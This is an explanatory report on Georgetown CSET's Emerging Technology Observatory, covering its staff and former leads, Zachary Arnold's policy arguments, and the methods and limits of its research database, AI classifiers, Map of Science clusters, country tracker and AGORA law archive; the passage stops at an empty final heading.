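# Who runs CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, and what its AI research data show

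## What the observatory is and who runs it now

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a free public platform of data tools on emerging technology, many of them about artificial intelligence. It is a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, D.C. CSET names nobody as head of ETO. As of July 2026, CSET's *Our Team* page lists Catherine Aiken as Director of Data Science and Research and Ronnie Kinoshita as her deputy. Two other entries mention ETO, those of Brian Love, a senior software engineer who works on it, and Adrian Thinnyun, a data research analyst who supports it.

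Aiken is probably the senior person responsible, but that is an inference. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) credits the center's data team with the year's updates to ETO's tools. On its *Data* page, where the newest item is dated September 15, 2026, CSET again names that team as the tools' maintainer and lists Aiken first among the team's staff. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Map of Patents* also credited the team as of July 28, 2026. CSET's public pages show no later appointment. The inference is safer for the data and software than for the rest of the job, because ETO's last project lead also handled product strategy, writing and outreach, and CSET may have split those duties among several people.

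Aiken is a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Maryland. According to CSET's *Catherine Aiken* page, she first worked at the center as its survey specialist, running all of its human-subjects research. Kinoshita held the same post before she became deputy director. CSET describes her current work as matching the data team's projects to its analysts' needs and the organization's strategy.

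### The center and its platform

CSET was founded in 2019 and studies the security implications of new technologies to inform policymakers. Since its early days, it has hired data scientists and Chinese-language specialists alongside policy analysts. Its data team now has nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis. Much of the team's work with them is bibliometrics, the measurement of research through records of publications, authors, affiliations and citations. For this, it uses the Merged Academic Corpus, CSET's combined database of scholarly publications.

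The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) opened its material to outsiders on September 28, 2022. According to its launch post, information about science and technology is abundant but scattered across articles, patents, news, job postings and financial records, and organizing it takes data scientists, software engineers and extensive quality control. Even large, wealthy organizations may be unable to do this. CSET had already done much of the work for its own analysts, so it proposed to collect and link the data so that users could focus on analysis. The Musk Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, paid for the first tools. ETO's *Support* page lists Open Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation as funders and the Musk Foundation as a past donor.

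The platform began with three tools. By late July 2026, with the Map of Patents in place, it offered eight:

- The Map of Science sorts the world's research literature into clusters of related papers, so that a user can find active or fast-growing topics.
- The Country Activity Tracker is a dashboard of AI research, patents and investment by country.
- The Supply Chain Explorer is a guide for non-experts to the materials, machines, companies and countries behind advanced computer chips.
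- The Research Almanac, which dates from May 2023, gives broad trends in research on AI, biotechnology, chips and cybersecurity.
- Scout, from September 2023, helps readers discover Chinese-language news and commentary on science and technology.
- AGORA, out of its test phase since December 2024, is a collection of laws, standards and other documents that govern AI.
- PATHWISE, from October 2025, maps education and jobs in emerging technology across the regions of the United States.
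- The Map of Patents, the newest, does for patents what the Map of Science does for papers.

The last of these covers patent documents from 107 patent authorities, grouped into more than 116,000 clusters, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's introductory post, *Chart the innovation landscape*. An algorithm forms the clusters from citations, similar wording and the classification codes that patent examiners assign. For each cluster, users can see the leading owners and inventors, recent growth and the share of applications that succeed.

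CSET's data page lists ten ETO tools, while its page about ETO lists eight, which matches the list above. Eight is the better figure, because ETO has withdrawn two tools. It announced this in its feed on March 25, 2026, in a post titled "Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT". Since July 2023, ORCA (Open-source software Research and Community Activity) had tracked the open-source software that researchers use. PARAT (Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker), which joined the platform in June 2024, collected companies' AI publications and patents, among other data. The feed gives no reasons for the withdrawal. Without PARAT, ETO has no tool devoted to companies' AI work, though the Research Almanac still covers companies active in research and the Map of Patents shows which companies own the patents in a cluster.

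### The people who led it

Zachary Arnold, a lawyer, was ETO's public face for most of its existence. He earned his law degree at Yale, clerked for a judge on the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit and practiced at the firm Latham & Watkins before joining CSET as a research fellow. There he wrote about AI investment, AI safety and the immigration of skilled workers. He was ETO's Analytic Lead by the time he presented its first three tools at CSET's event *Introducing the Emerging Technology Observatory*. He still had that title on September 13, 2024, when he was a guest on the podcast episode *Helen Toner and Zach Arnold on a Common Agenda for AI Doomers* (Frazier, Toner and colleagues, 2024).

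He later became Project Lead. According to CSET's *Zachary Arnold* page, where he is now listed under alumni, he handled product strategy, research, analytic writing, and user outreach in that role. He has also been a fellow with the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations.

Jennifer Melot led the engineering as ETO's Technical Lead, according to CSET's *Jennifer Melot* page. She was previously a senior software engineer on the data team, where she automated the pipelines that feed data into CSET's systems and designed user interfaces. Before that, she worked on software for human language at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center. CSET now lists her as an alumna too. Neither her departure date nor Arnold's is public, but both had left by July 2026, since neither is on that month's team page.

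ETO continued its work during the change. In 2026 it added titles and summaries to the Map of Science's clusters (April 27), updated PATHWISE (June 16) and released the Map of Patents.

CSET appointed Helen Toner as interim executive director from September 2, 2025, succeeding Dewey Murdick. Toner had been at the center since its founding and was its director of strategy and foundational research grants when she was appointed. A CSET notice of April 22, 2026 still called her interim, but by the summer of 2026 both the team page and CSET's page on Toner listed her as Executive Director. Project ATLAS, one of the priorities she set out in the annual report, bears directly on ETO. In that project, the data team builds on the Map of Science, using language models to extract information from scientific papers and spot emerging fields.

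### What Arnold argued

Arnold also wrote and testified under his own name while he was at CSET. The opinions in that work are his and his co-authors', and ETO's figures do not depend on them, but they show how the person who shaped the platform thought about China and AI regulation.

On March 19, 2021, Arnold testified at a hearing on American investment in China held by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Arnold, 2021), he thought that cutting off American money would not, for the most part, slow Chinese technology. He agreed that money matters, because young companies need investors who will tolerate risk, and a single high-end lithography machine, which draws the circuits on a chip, cost about $170 million. But the Chinese state intervenes heavily to supply capital,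 partly through "guidance funds", which pool public and private money and steer it into strategic industries. These funds move enormous sums but have often faltered, and he called their long-term contribution uncertain.

Arnold thought that lack of capital was not what held Chinese firms back, and that they depended more on other foreign inputs such as expertise. He therefore concluded that a ban on buying shares on mainland exchanges would change little. Wider restrictions might do more, but at a significant cost to American investors. He wanted any limits to be well targeted and shared with allies, and he expected more from building up American talent. In its release on the hearing, CSET quoted him in favor of limiting investment in companies that violate human rights.

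Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, took the opposite view of American capital. Pottinger (2024) called American know-how and capital the "seeds and fertilizer" of China's military might, and said that American companies and funds had helped pay for its modernization, sometimes unintentionally. He and Arnold agree about know-how, but they are partly answering different questions about capital. American funds can have backed firms that serve the Chinese military even if those firms would have found the money elsewhere. Arnold's argument depends on the firms having other sources of money, but the main alternative is state funding, whose results he thought uncertain. His distinction between money and expertise is also less firm than it looks, because venture investors often provide advice and contacts as well as money.

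Another point in Arnold's testimony is now dated. He told the commission that some aspects of "military-civil fusion", China's policy of joining civilian industry to the armed forces, are "easily exaggerated", though he added that China had shown signs of being able to commandeer private firms. But in 2025 his colleagues at CSET examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defense contract awards, and Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick wrote, in a passage CSET reprinted in its annual report, that fusion was "no longer an aspiration in Beijing" and had become a reality.

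Arnold also complained in the testimony that China had invested heavily in monitoring foreign science while the United States had made no similar effort, so Americans lacked insight into much of what China was doing. ETO opened eighteen months later, and Scout is meant to address this gap.

By 2023 he had turned to the regulation of AI. With Micah Musser, a former CSET analyst then in law school, he wrote *The Next Frontier in AI Regulation Is Procedure* for the legal site Lawfare (Arnold and Musser, 2023). They pointed out that much existing law already applies to AI, contrary to the common belief that it is unregulated. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive products whether or not they contain AI. In employment, federal officials use a "four-fifths rule", under which they presume discrimination if one group passes a selection at less than 80 percent of the rate of another.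 If an employer's software passes half of the men who apply and 35 percent of the women, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, and the presumption applies just as it would to a human recruiter.

Arnold and Musser attributed the lack of enforcement partly to agencies' caution about using old powers on new technology, but they put more weight on procedure, meaning who may sue, what evidence counts and who hears the case. They cited nineteenth-century victims of stagecoach crashes, whose right to damages was nearly worthless because the rules of evidence barred anyone with an interest in the outcome, including the victim, from testifying. They also pointed out that Congress let private citizens sue polluters in the 1970s and consumers sue telemarketers in 1991, because agencies in both fields could not keep up alone. They thought lawmakers should settle these procedural questions for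 AI before writing new rules, or at least at the same time.

The main objection is that procedure can only enforce rules that exist. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue that lawmakers must draw substantive lines, and that transparency, bias reduction and codes of ethics do not add up to the rule of law. They say even an unbiased system can threaten vulnerable people. They are mostly criticizing industry-led measures, and a right to sue is stronger than a code of ethics, but a citizen suit still can't help someone harmed in a way the law allows. Arnold and Musser conceded that existing law would not be enough by itself, so the disagreement is largely about what to do first. Their example of the stagecoach victims is a fair reason not to leave procedure until last.

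A year later, in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) addressed a feud among people who wanted AI regulated. The "doomers" fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while the "ethicists" care about present harms such as surveillance and bad working conditions. Arnold and Toner warned that the two camps were making way for industry lobbyists by attacking each other, and listed policies that each camp could support for its own reasons. They wanted government to hire more people who understand AI and fund better ways to measure what AI systems can do. Independent auditors would check the systems, perhaps under a public board like the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies. They also wanted a public register of AI incidents, more disclosure by developers, and clear rules on who pays when AI does damage.

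The AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* makes a fairly strong case that a program everybody can accept may be too weak to matter. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warns that weak regulation can be as harmful as none because it lends the industry legitimacy. Its example is a federal law that requires basic disclosures and bars states from requiring more. This is an argument against the disclosure item if Congress passes it alone. It applies less to liability and independent audits, which would cost companies money.

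The hoped-for alliance has partly come about. In 2025 a broad opposition defeated a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era* that the coalition for regulation is much wider than before. She adds that it is easy to agree on what to oppose and harder to say what to support. Arnold and Toner had tried to say what to support, but on Kak's account that was still missing.

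Arnold and Adrian Thinnyun, who still works on ETO, published an article in *The National Interest* on July 24, 2025. According to CSET's *Why Donald Trump’s AI Strategy Needs More Safeguards* (2025), they called for an industry-led system of AI self-regulation built around learning from experience. Their model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. They argued that companies that want AI to be widely used have reason to police one another, because an accident could turn the public against AI as Three Mile Island had turned many people against nuclear power.

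Critics doubt that companies will police themselves. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* places exclusive self-regulation by industry somewhere between "naïveté and hubris". The nuclear institute's self-regulation was not exclusive, because a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licensed the plants and could shut them down. AI had no equivalent regulator when Thinnyun and Arnold wrote. There is also some tension with Arnold's earlier work with Toner, which said that AI companies should not be "grading their own homework" and asked for outside auditors. Review by a company's rivals is better than self-grading, but a good deal less independent than review by outside auditors.

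In 2026 a related idea, which includes government supervision, gained powerful supporters. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage industry and oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposed a version for AI in April, and Google adopted the structure in June. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan for such a body on July 14. By September the Trump administration was reportedly considering one. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) recalls the newspaper's earlier argument that all such bodies are opaque and unaccountable and use powers that belong to government, but allows that one may be the right fit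 for frontier AI, which moves faster than federal rulemaking.

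## How the research database and the Map of Science work

ETO's figures on research come from one database, the Merged Academic Corpus (MAC), which holds records of more than 280 million scholarly publications. The Research Almanac, the Country Activity Tracker and the Map of Science all draw on it. Software does nearly all the merging and labeling of these records, and its errors affect the totals. To see where these errors arise, suppose researchers in Washington and Beijing write a paper on making language models refuse dangerous requests. They post it in December 2023 on arXiv, an open repository of research papers, and a conference publishes it the following summer.

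### From paper to record

ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus lists five sources of records: arXiv, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, Papers with Code and The Lens, a commercial index. Programs normally collect new records every week. The example paper probably arrives several times, once from arXiv and again from each index that covers it.

The programs therefore look for duplicates. They strip accents, punctuation and spaces from titles and abstracts to remove trivial differences. Two records count as the same paper if they agree on two of four items: title, abstract, list of references and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). One of the four is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. A further test catches records from the same year with almost identical text. In the example, the arXiv and conference versions share a title and authors, so they merge. The merged record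 takes the earlier year, 2023. If the authors had rewritten the title, abstract and references for the conference, the paper might count twice. Records with missing information are the hardest to merge, and about half the records in the corpus have no abstract.

CSET's software then matches the authors to organizations. It turns the affiliations printed on the paper into standard names and looks these up in the Research Organization Registry, a public list that also gives each organization's country. A model supplies the country when the registry has no entry. The software assigns the example paper to both the United States and China, and keeps both even if the author in Washington later moves to Oxford. No country is listed for 28 percent of the distinct organizations, though the share of papers affected is probably smaller because obscure organizations publish less. The software also doesn't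 group the parts of a company together, so Google Research and Google Cloud Services can appear as separate organizations.

This matching software was part of a large revision in October 2025. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* (2025) reports that the software added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and 3 million organization affiliations. Some counts fell because it also corrected wrong affiliations. At the same time, CSET removed data from Web of Science, a commercial index, and lost roughly 7 percent of the publications in the corpus. ETO found the loss fairly even across regions and fields, with no notable effect on totals. It also changed its model of research fields, which moved some papers to different fields. Figures from before October 2025 are therefore a poor baseline for later ones, because the revision may account for the difference.

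Sources take time to add papers, so as a rule of thumb ETO treats data for the most recent two years as possibly incomplete. In late 2026, for example, an apparent fall in a country's output for 2025 may only mean that sources have not yet added all of that year's papers.

The database doesn't include unpublished research. Companies and armed forces keep much of their work private, and ETO can't tell how much, or how including it would change its figures. This is a serious gap for AI, where private companies build the most capable systems. The database is also missing many journals available only in China.

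### How a paper gets its labels

ETO gives every paper general subject labels from a set of 19 disciplines, such as computer science, and 281 narrower fields, with finer divisions for nine fields of special interest. A model converts the Wikipedia articles on each subject into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and does the same for each paper. The closer the two embeddings, the higher the paper's score for that subject. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version that measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. That version produced about 230 billion scores for 207 million publications.

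Each paper is labeled with the three disciplines and three fields that have the highest scores, even if the fit is weak. ETO considers the results reliable in the aggregate but sometimes questionable for a single paper.

AI needs a separate label because it crosses fields. For example, a paper that uses a neural network to read X-rays may score highest for medicine. CSET therefore trained a classifier on arXiv, where authors tag their papers by subject and volunteer editors correct the tags. The classifier is a version of SPECTER, a language model for scientific text, and it learned to predict from a title and abstract whether a paper would carry an AI tag. CSET then ran it on all other papers in the corpus from 2010 onward that had an English title or abstract. Similar models label computer vision, language processing, robotics and cybersecurity. Papers labeled as computer vision, language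 processing or robotics automatically count as AI.

*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) tested the AI classifier on 234,353 arXiv papers, of which 37,136 had AI tags. Of the papers the classifier flagged, 89 percent had an AI tag (its precision), and it found 87 percent of the papers that had one (its recall). It found about 32,300 AI papers, missed 4,800 and wrongly flagged 4,000. Because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, the total is only about 2 percent too low, which makes the classifier better for counting papers than for judging individual ones.

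The classifier's accuracy outside arXiv is less certain, because the other papers have no expert tags to check against. AI papers were 16 percent of the test set, but the classifier flagged under 4 percent of the larger collection to which CSET applied it. When AI papers are rarer, the same error rate makes false positives a larger share of the flagged papers. On arXiv, the classifier wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the papers that were not about AI. The same rate in the larger collection would put more than a million wrong papers among the 2.7 million it flagged. The real number is probably well below that, because much of the world's research is in subjects like medicine, which are harder to confuse with AI than the computer science, mathematics and physics that make up most of arXiv.

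The tags from arXiv may also not be the best training data. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) found that a classifier trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT models was 82 percent accurate, nine percentage points more than one trained on arXiv's tags. ETO's documentation still describes training its AI classifier on arXiv's tags.

AI safety was harder to label because no repository has a tag for it. ETO staff wrote a definition that includes robustness, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment, and sorted 2,806 papers by hand. They then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them searches for particular words or publication dates, and trained a model on the rules' combined results. It reached 73 percent precision and 80 percent recall. When other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of the papers, they agreed with the first labels only 75 percent of the time. Much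 of the model's error may therefore come from the vagueness of the subject, and a count of AI safety papers is best treated as an estimate under one reasonable definition.

For large language models and chips, CSET simply asks a language model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, first summarizes the paper in one sentence. It then decides from the summary whether the work concerns the development of language models, the design and fabrication of chips, or neither. Aiken and colleagues checked samples by hand and reported these results for papers published since 2010:

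| Label | Papers found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 507,828 | 80% | 75% |
| Development of language models | 58,764 | 88% | 100% |
| Chip design and fabrication | 1,198,381 | 86% | 73% |

The perfect recall for language models is likely an overestimate. ETO sends Gemini only the papers that already have the AI label, so it loses any paper on language models that the AI classifier missed. The example paper should easily get the AI label and has a good chance of getting the AI safety and language model labels too.

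### How much the method matters

Before choosing the classifier for English papers, Schoeberl and colleagues compared it with three other ways of finding AI research. They used 72.6 million publications from 2010 onward, each with at least one citation link to another. The first method was a search for 104 English and 35 Chinese terms, such as "deep learning". The second counted papers with AI or machine learning among their three highest-scoring fields. The third took every paper in Map of Science clusters where most papers seemed to be about AI.

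| Method | AI papers found | With a Chinese affiliation | Papers found from top AI conferences | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 44% | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| Fields | 2.72 million | 41% | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| Classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 76% | 89% | 72% |

The highest count is 57 percent above the lowest. The totals from the field method and the classifier differ by only about 8,000 papers, but just 56 percent of the papers each method finds also appear in the other's results. Five million papers counted as AI under at least one method, but only about 595,000 under all four.

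The definition of AI also affects the size of China's lead over the United States in AI papers. The share of papers with an American affiliation was 13 or 14 percent under every method, while the Chinese share varied by nine percentage points. Papers with Chinese affiliations therefore outnumbered those with American ones by about 3.4 to 1 in the keyword search and 2.7 to 1 with the classifier.

The classifier did best on both tests, though the tests favored it because it had trained on arXiv's tags and many of the conference papers are on arXiv. But some of its supposed misses were not mistakes. One, a study of the anonymous online marketplace Silk Road, counted as AI research only because it had appeared at a conference on the list. CSET recommended the classifier for English text and keywords for Chinese. The totals are now out of date because the corpus then included Web of Science and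 a large Chinese database, both of which CSET has since lost.

### How papers form clusters

The Map of Science groups papers into research clusters without using a list of subjects. Each cluster is a set of papers with unusually close links to one another. Until December 2025, the only links were citations. According to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* (2025), this sometimes put papers on very different subjects together because one cited another. For instance, a biologist may cite a statistician for a formula. ETO now bases clusters on both citations and similar wording in titles and abstracts.

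CSET's *Map of Science*, the public code for the tool, shows how citation links and text links combine. A citation from a paper with 10 references has a weight of 1/10, and one from a paper with 100 references has a weight of 1/100. To compare wording, a program converts each paper's title and abstract into an embedding and links the paper to the ten others most like it. It then scales the two sets of links to have the same total weight. If the text links add up to 300 and the citation links to 100, the program multiplies the text links by 0.25 and the citation links by 0.75, so each set totals 75.

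The Leiden algorithm then looks for the grouping that has the most links between papers in the same cluster, compared with chance. The search is partly random, so CSET runs it five times, discards unstable links and runs it again. CSET also breaks up clusters of fewer than 50 papers and moves each paper to the cluster it has the strongest links with.

ETO forms its clusters only from papers that are more than 1,000 days old and have enough citations or references, according to its *Documentation* for the clusters. It then adds younger papers to the existing clusters. The example paper was about two years old at the last clustering, in 2025, so it went into a cluster that older papers had defined. No paper from after early 2023 shaped the present clusters. The age rule makes the clusters more stable, but the Map may be slow to show a new line of research as its own cluster, which is a drawback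 in a field that moves as fast as AI.

The new clusters can't be matched to the old ones. The Map had more than 120,000 clusters in 2023 and now has nearly 92,000. CSET computed the new ones from scratch, with a different rule and a changed corpus. Papers from one old cluster may now be in several new ones, and the identification numbers are arbitrary. Someone who followed a cluster in 2024 cannot look up the same cluster today and see whether it grew. Between clusterings, CSET adds papers to clusters but does not redraw them, so the Map does not show fields splitting or merging.

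In April 2026, ETO added a title and a one-sentence summary to each cluster in the Map of Science (*New update to the Map of Science*, 2026). Before that, users had to guess a cluster's subject from an ID number and a list of keywords. Gemini generates the titles and summaries from the cluster's main fields, its keywords and the titles of its ten most central papers, and a second prompt makes the wording neutral and short. CSET checks only a subset by hand for invented content. Because the summaries draw on so little of each cluster, they are useful for finding a cluster but weak evidence of what all of its papers are about. In July 2026, ETO released the clusters as a free dataset, so outsiders can examine them without the Map.

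### When a cluster counts as AI

A user who filters the Map for AI sees every cluster in which at least 10 percent of the papers from the past five years have the AI label. A cluster with 400 papers from that period, for example, needs at least 40 with the label. ETO's *Documentation* for the Map gives the same rule for AI safety, language models, chips and the other special subjects.

The low threshold suits exploration because it brings up areas, such as medical imaging, where AI is one tool among several, but it is unsuitable for counting. Counting every paper in the first cluster would include 352 that are not about AI, and leaving out the second cluster would miss 36 that are. CSET's own studies have usually treated a cluster as an AI cluster only if most of its papers are about AI, so their cluster counts are much lower than the filter's. Users can set a different percentage in the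 Map's advanced filters.

### The forecast of extreme growth

The Map also marks clusters that ETO expects to grow unusually fast, currently about 5 percent of all clusters. "Extreme growth" means at least 8 percent a year for three years, or about 26 percent in total. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021), which describes the original model, applies the 8 percent to a cluster's share of world research, so a cluster with 100 of every million papers would have to reach about 126. If world output also grew by 4 percent a year, the cluster's number of papers would rise by about 42 percent over the three years.

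The model considers only clusters with at least 20 papers from the past 12 months. It scores them on four measures, given here with their weights:

- The youth of the cluster's papers (0.473).
- How recently the cluster's share of world research peaked (0.292).
- The number of its papers in 250 leading journals and conferences, on a logarithmic scale (0.113).
- How recent the citations to its papers are (0.1).

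Rahkovsky and colleagues put the measures on a common scale, ranked nearly 56,000 clusters by their total score and marked the top 2,000. To test the method, they used old data to make forecasts for three periods between 2014 and 2019, then compared the forecasts with what had happened. They divided the number of correct forecasts of extreme growth by the sum of correct forecasts, false alarms and misses. The result averaged 0.17, where 1 would be perfect.

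A score of 0.17 means that if the model marks 100 clusters, and the same number actually take off, about 29 of its picks are right. Random picks would get about four right. The average score for AI clusters was slightly higher, at 0.19, but scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly because the set of AI clusters changed with each run of the clustering algorithm.

These results describe the old clusters, which were based only on citations and used sources that CSET has largely replaced. ETO still refers users to the 2021 paper for the model's accuracy, so its accuracy on the new clusters is unknown. The new clusters may be easier to forecast if they are more coherent, as ETO intended. For now, the mark is little more than a reason to look at a cluster more closely.

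Project ATLAS began around the start of 2026 with money from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Its promised results, listed in CSET's *Project Atlas*, include new ways to predict growth, better summaries of papers and patents, an expanded Research Almanac, the Map of Patents, measures of how science gets applied, and links to other open databases. On May 28, 2026, CSET brought together 16 experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofits to discuss how to connect data on papers with data on patents. Aiken and Kinoshita reported on the discussion in CSET's *Creating ATLAS* (2026), published in September.

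## How the country tracker and the AI law archive work

The Country Activity Tracker covers only AI. It takes its papers from the same database as the Map of Science, but totals them by country and adds data on patents and private investment. *Country AI Activity Metrics*, the free ETO dataset behind most of the tool, uses a different source and a different rule for assigning items to countries for each of the three measures. ETO updates the tracker at least once a quarter. The latest major update in ETO's log for the tool was in October 2025, when CSET revised the corpus.

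### Papers and citations

For research, the tracker shows how many papers with the AI label each country produced each year. A paper counts toward a country if at least one author gives an affiliation there, whatever the author's nationality.

ETO uses full counting, which means a paper with authors in several countries counts as one paper for each country. Several authors in the same country still add only one paper to that country's total. The main alternative, fractional counting, divides each paper among the countries involved.

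Suppose that of 100 papers, 40 have only American authors, 50 have only Chinese authors and 10 have both. Full counting gives the United States 50 papers and China 60, for a total of 110. Fractional counting, which splits each joint paper evenly, gives them 45 and 55. ETO counts a joint paper once for each country, so adding up its national totals would overstate the world total.

Full counting shows how many papers a country's researchers helped write, while fractional counting shows how much of the work to credit to them. Full counting favors countries whose researchers often work with foreigners, because a country that supplies one author in twenty on each of 1,000 papers gets the same total as a country whose researchers wrote 1,000 papers by themselves.

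The tracker also gives the number of citations to each country's papers, a rough sign of whether other researchers used the work, which the number of papers doesn't measure. But joint papers can distort the citation counts. In the example, suppose each joint paper has 30 citations and every other paper has five. The United States then has 500 citations and China 550, although the 100 papers have only 750 in total. The ten joint papers supply more than half of each country's citations. American papers average 10 citations and Chinese papers about 9, even though each country's other papers all have five.

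Recent papers have also had little time to collect citations, which ETO lists by the year the cited paper appeared. A country whose output grew recently will therefore look weaker on citations than on papers, whatever the quality of its work. The dataset marks the years for which its counts of papers, patents and investment are incomplete, but it doesn't do this for citations, because ETO had not yet worked out how incomplete they were.

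The tracker also shares the corpus's gaps in Chinese-language publications, so China's count of papers is probably too low.

### Patents

Inventors often apply for a patent on the same invention in several countries, and each application produces its own documents. ETO groups these documents into a "patent family" and counts the family as one patent. The dataset has more than 360,000 AI-related families from 52 patent offices. The records come from The Lens, PATSTAT (a database of world patents) and the company 1790 Analytics, which worked with CSET on a method for finding AI patents through keywords and the offices' classification codes.

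ETO assigns each patent family to the office where the inventor first applied, and to the year of that application. Suppose a Korean company applies first in the United States in 2021, then in South Korea in 2022, and only the Korean office grants a patent. The tracker would show one patent for the United States in 2021 and list it as granted, because one grant anywhere in the family is enough.

The tracker therefore measures where people first seek patent protection, which may not be where they live. The dataset's documentation says the match is imperfect and that about half of applications at the American office come from overseas, but the ETO guide to the tracker calls the place of first filing a generally good proxy for the inventor's country. The guide is probably closer to the truth, because that half includes many applications from foreign companies that applied at home first, and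 ETO assigns those patent families to the home country. The proxy is least accurate for companies that skip their home office because their main market is elsewhere.

Patents are also the slowest of the three measures. Some patent offices take years to release their data, so the last several years are incomplete, and an apparent fall in AI patents at the end of the series is usually weak evidence of a real decline.

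### Private investment

The investment figures come from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and deals. They cover equity investment, such as venture capital, in privately held AI companies. ETO counts each investment under the recipient company's country. It gives one total for deals with a disclosed value and another that also includes estimates for undisclosed deals.

There is no single definition of an AI company, and ETO deliberately uses a broad one. ETO counts all investment in a company as AI investment if the company meets either of two criteria, even if AI is a small part of its business. Many companies belong to more than one field, such as finance and education, and investment in them counts in each, so adding up the fields overstates the total.

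The largest omission is publicly traded companies. The data exclude money that investors put into Google's or Microsoft's shares, as well as what those companies spend on their own research and data centers. The figures are a reasonable guide to AI startups but a poor one to a country's total AI spending. Crunchbase also has less information about companies with a low public profile.

The tracker's figures on cross-border investment can overstate how much a country's investors put in. Several investors usually take part in a deal, and they rarely disclose how much each one paid, so ETO counts the full value of every deal that had at least one investor from a given country. If an American fund puts $2 million into a Chinese company's $100 million round, the table shows $100 million for American investors. The tracker therefore can't show how much American money went into Chinese technology,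 the subject of Arnold's 2021 testimony. At best it gives an upper limit for the deals in Crunchbase.

### Which documents AGORA includes

AGORA, the AI GOvernance and Regulatory Archive, required much more human work than the tracker. ETO built it with researchers at Purdue University. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that a law, regulation, standard or similar document qualifies if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI. The document doesn't have to contain the words "artificial intelligence", and rules on self-driving cars or synthetic media can qualify. AGORA excludes bills that mention AI only in passing or only in their introductory findings.

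The archive also excludes older laws that apply to AI along with everything else. AGORA does not include the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but it could include a federal guideline on how the act applies to discriminatory software. The team excluded general laws because the number that might affect AI is practically unlimited. This is a sensible way to keep the archive manageable, but it leaves out much of the law that Arnold and Musser had in mind when they argued that AI was already regulated.

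Screeners look for candidates in official sources, such as Congress's website, and in lists by other organizations. One person decides whether a document qualifies, and can consult colleagues on hard cases. If a long law is mostly about other things, the team keeps only the parts about AI and makes each relevant section or group of sections a separate AGORA document. The usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American defense policy.

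By July 2024, the team had finished work on 168 documents, 140 of which were U.S. federal laws or regulations, or parts of them. The archive now has more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Expanded collaboration to boost critical AI governance data and tracking tool*, which also announced that teams from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University would join Purdue's in finding and annotating documents. The archive is still far from complete. When ETO's *Exploring California's 2024 AI Bills in AGORA* appeared in November 2025, it had only eight of the 18 AI laws California enacted in 2024.

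### Summaries and tags

An annotator reads each document in full, writes a short and a long summary, and decides which of 77 tags apply. The summaries are mainly there to help users skim. The tags have stricter rules, and annotators may consider only the operative text and what it states or clearly implies. The tags fall into five groups:

- Risk factors are features that make an AI system more likely to cause harm, such as bias or poor security.
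- Harms are the possible consequences, such as injury or financial loss.
- Governance strategies are what the document does about AI, for example requiring an evaluation or setting up a new office.
- Incentives for compliance include fines and subsidies.
- Application domains are the sectors concerned, such as health care or defense.

A second annotator then reviews the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the first. To test this process, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators and compared the results. The pairs agreed on 91.4 percent of their decisions, which comes to 0.83 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. (The paper presents the first figure as corrected for chance too, but the two figures fit together only if it is plain agreement.)

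Agreement is often easy because most tags obviously don't apply to most documents, so these results are less reassuring than they look. With 77 tags, 91.4 percent agreement leaves six or seven disagreements per document, and the average document in the archive had only about ten tags. On the least reliable tag, the pairs agreed on 15 of the 21 documents. AGORA's tags are good for finding documents and seeing broad patterns, but small differences between two tags may be noise.

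The MIT AI Risk Initiative, one of the new partners, uses language models to sort AGORA's documents by risk, sector, legal status and other categories. These labels supplement human annotators' tags. CSET's *Mapping the AI governance landscape* describes the pilot, in which researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents before mapping more than 950. Six documents is a very small test, and the initiative says the resulting patterns are indicative and need further analysis.

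### AGORA in use

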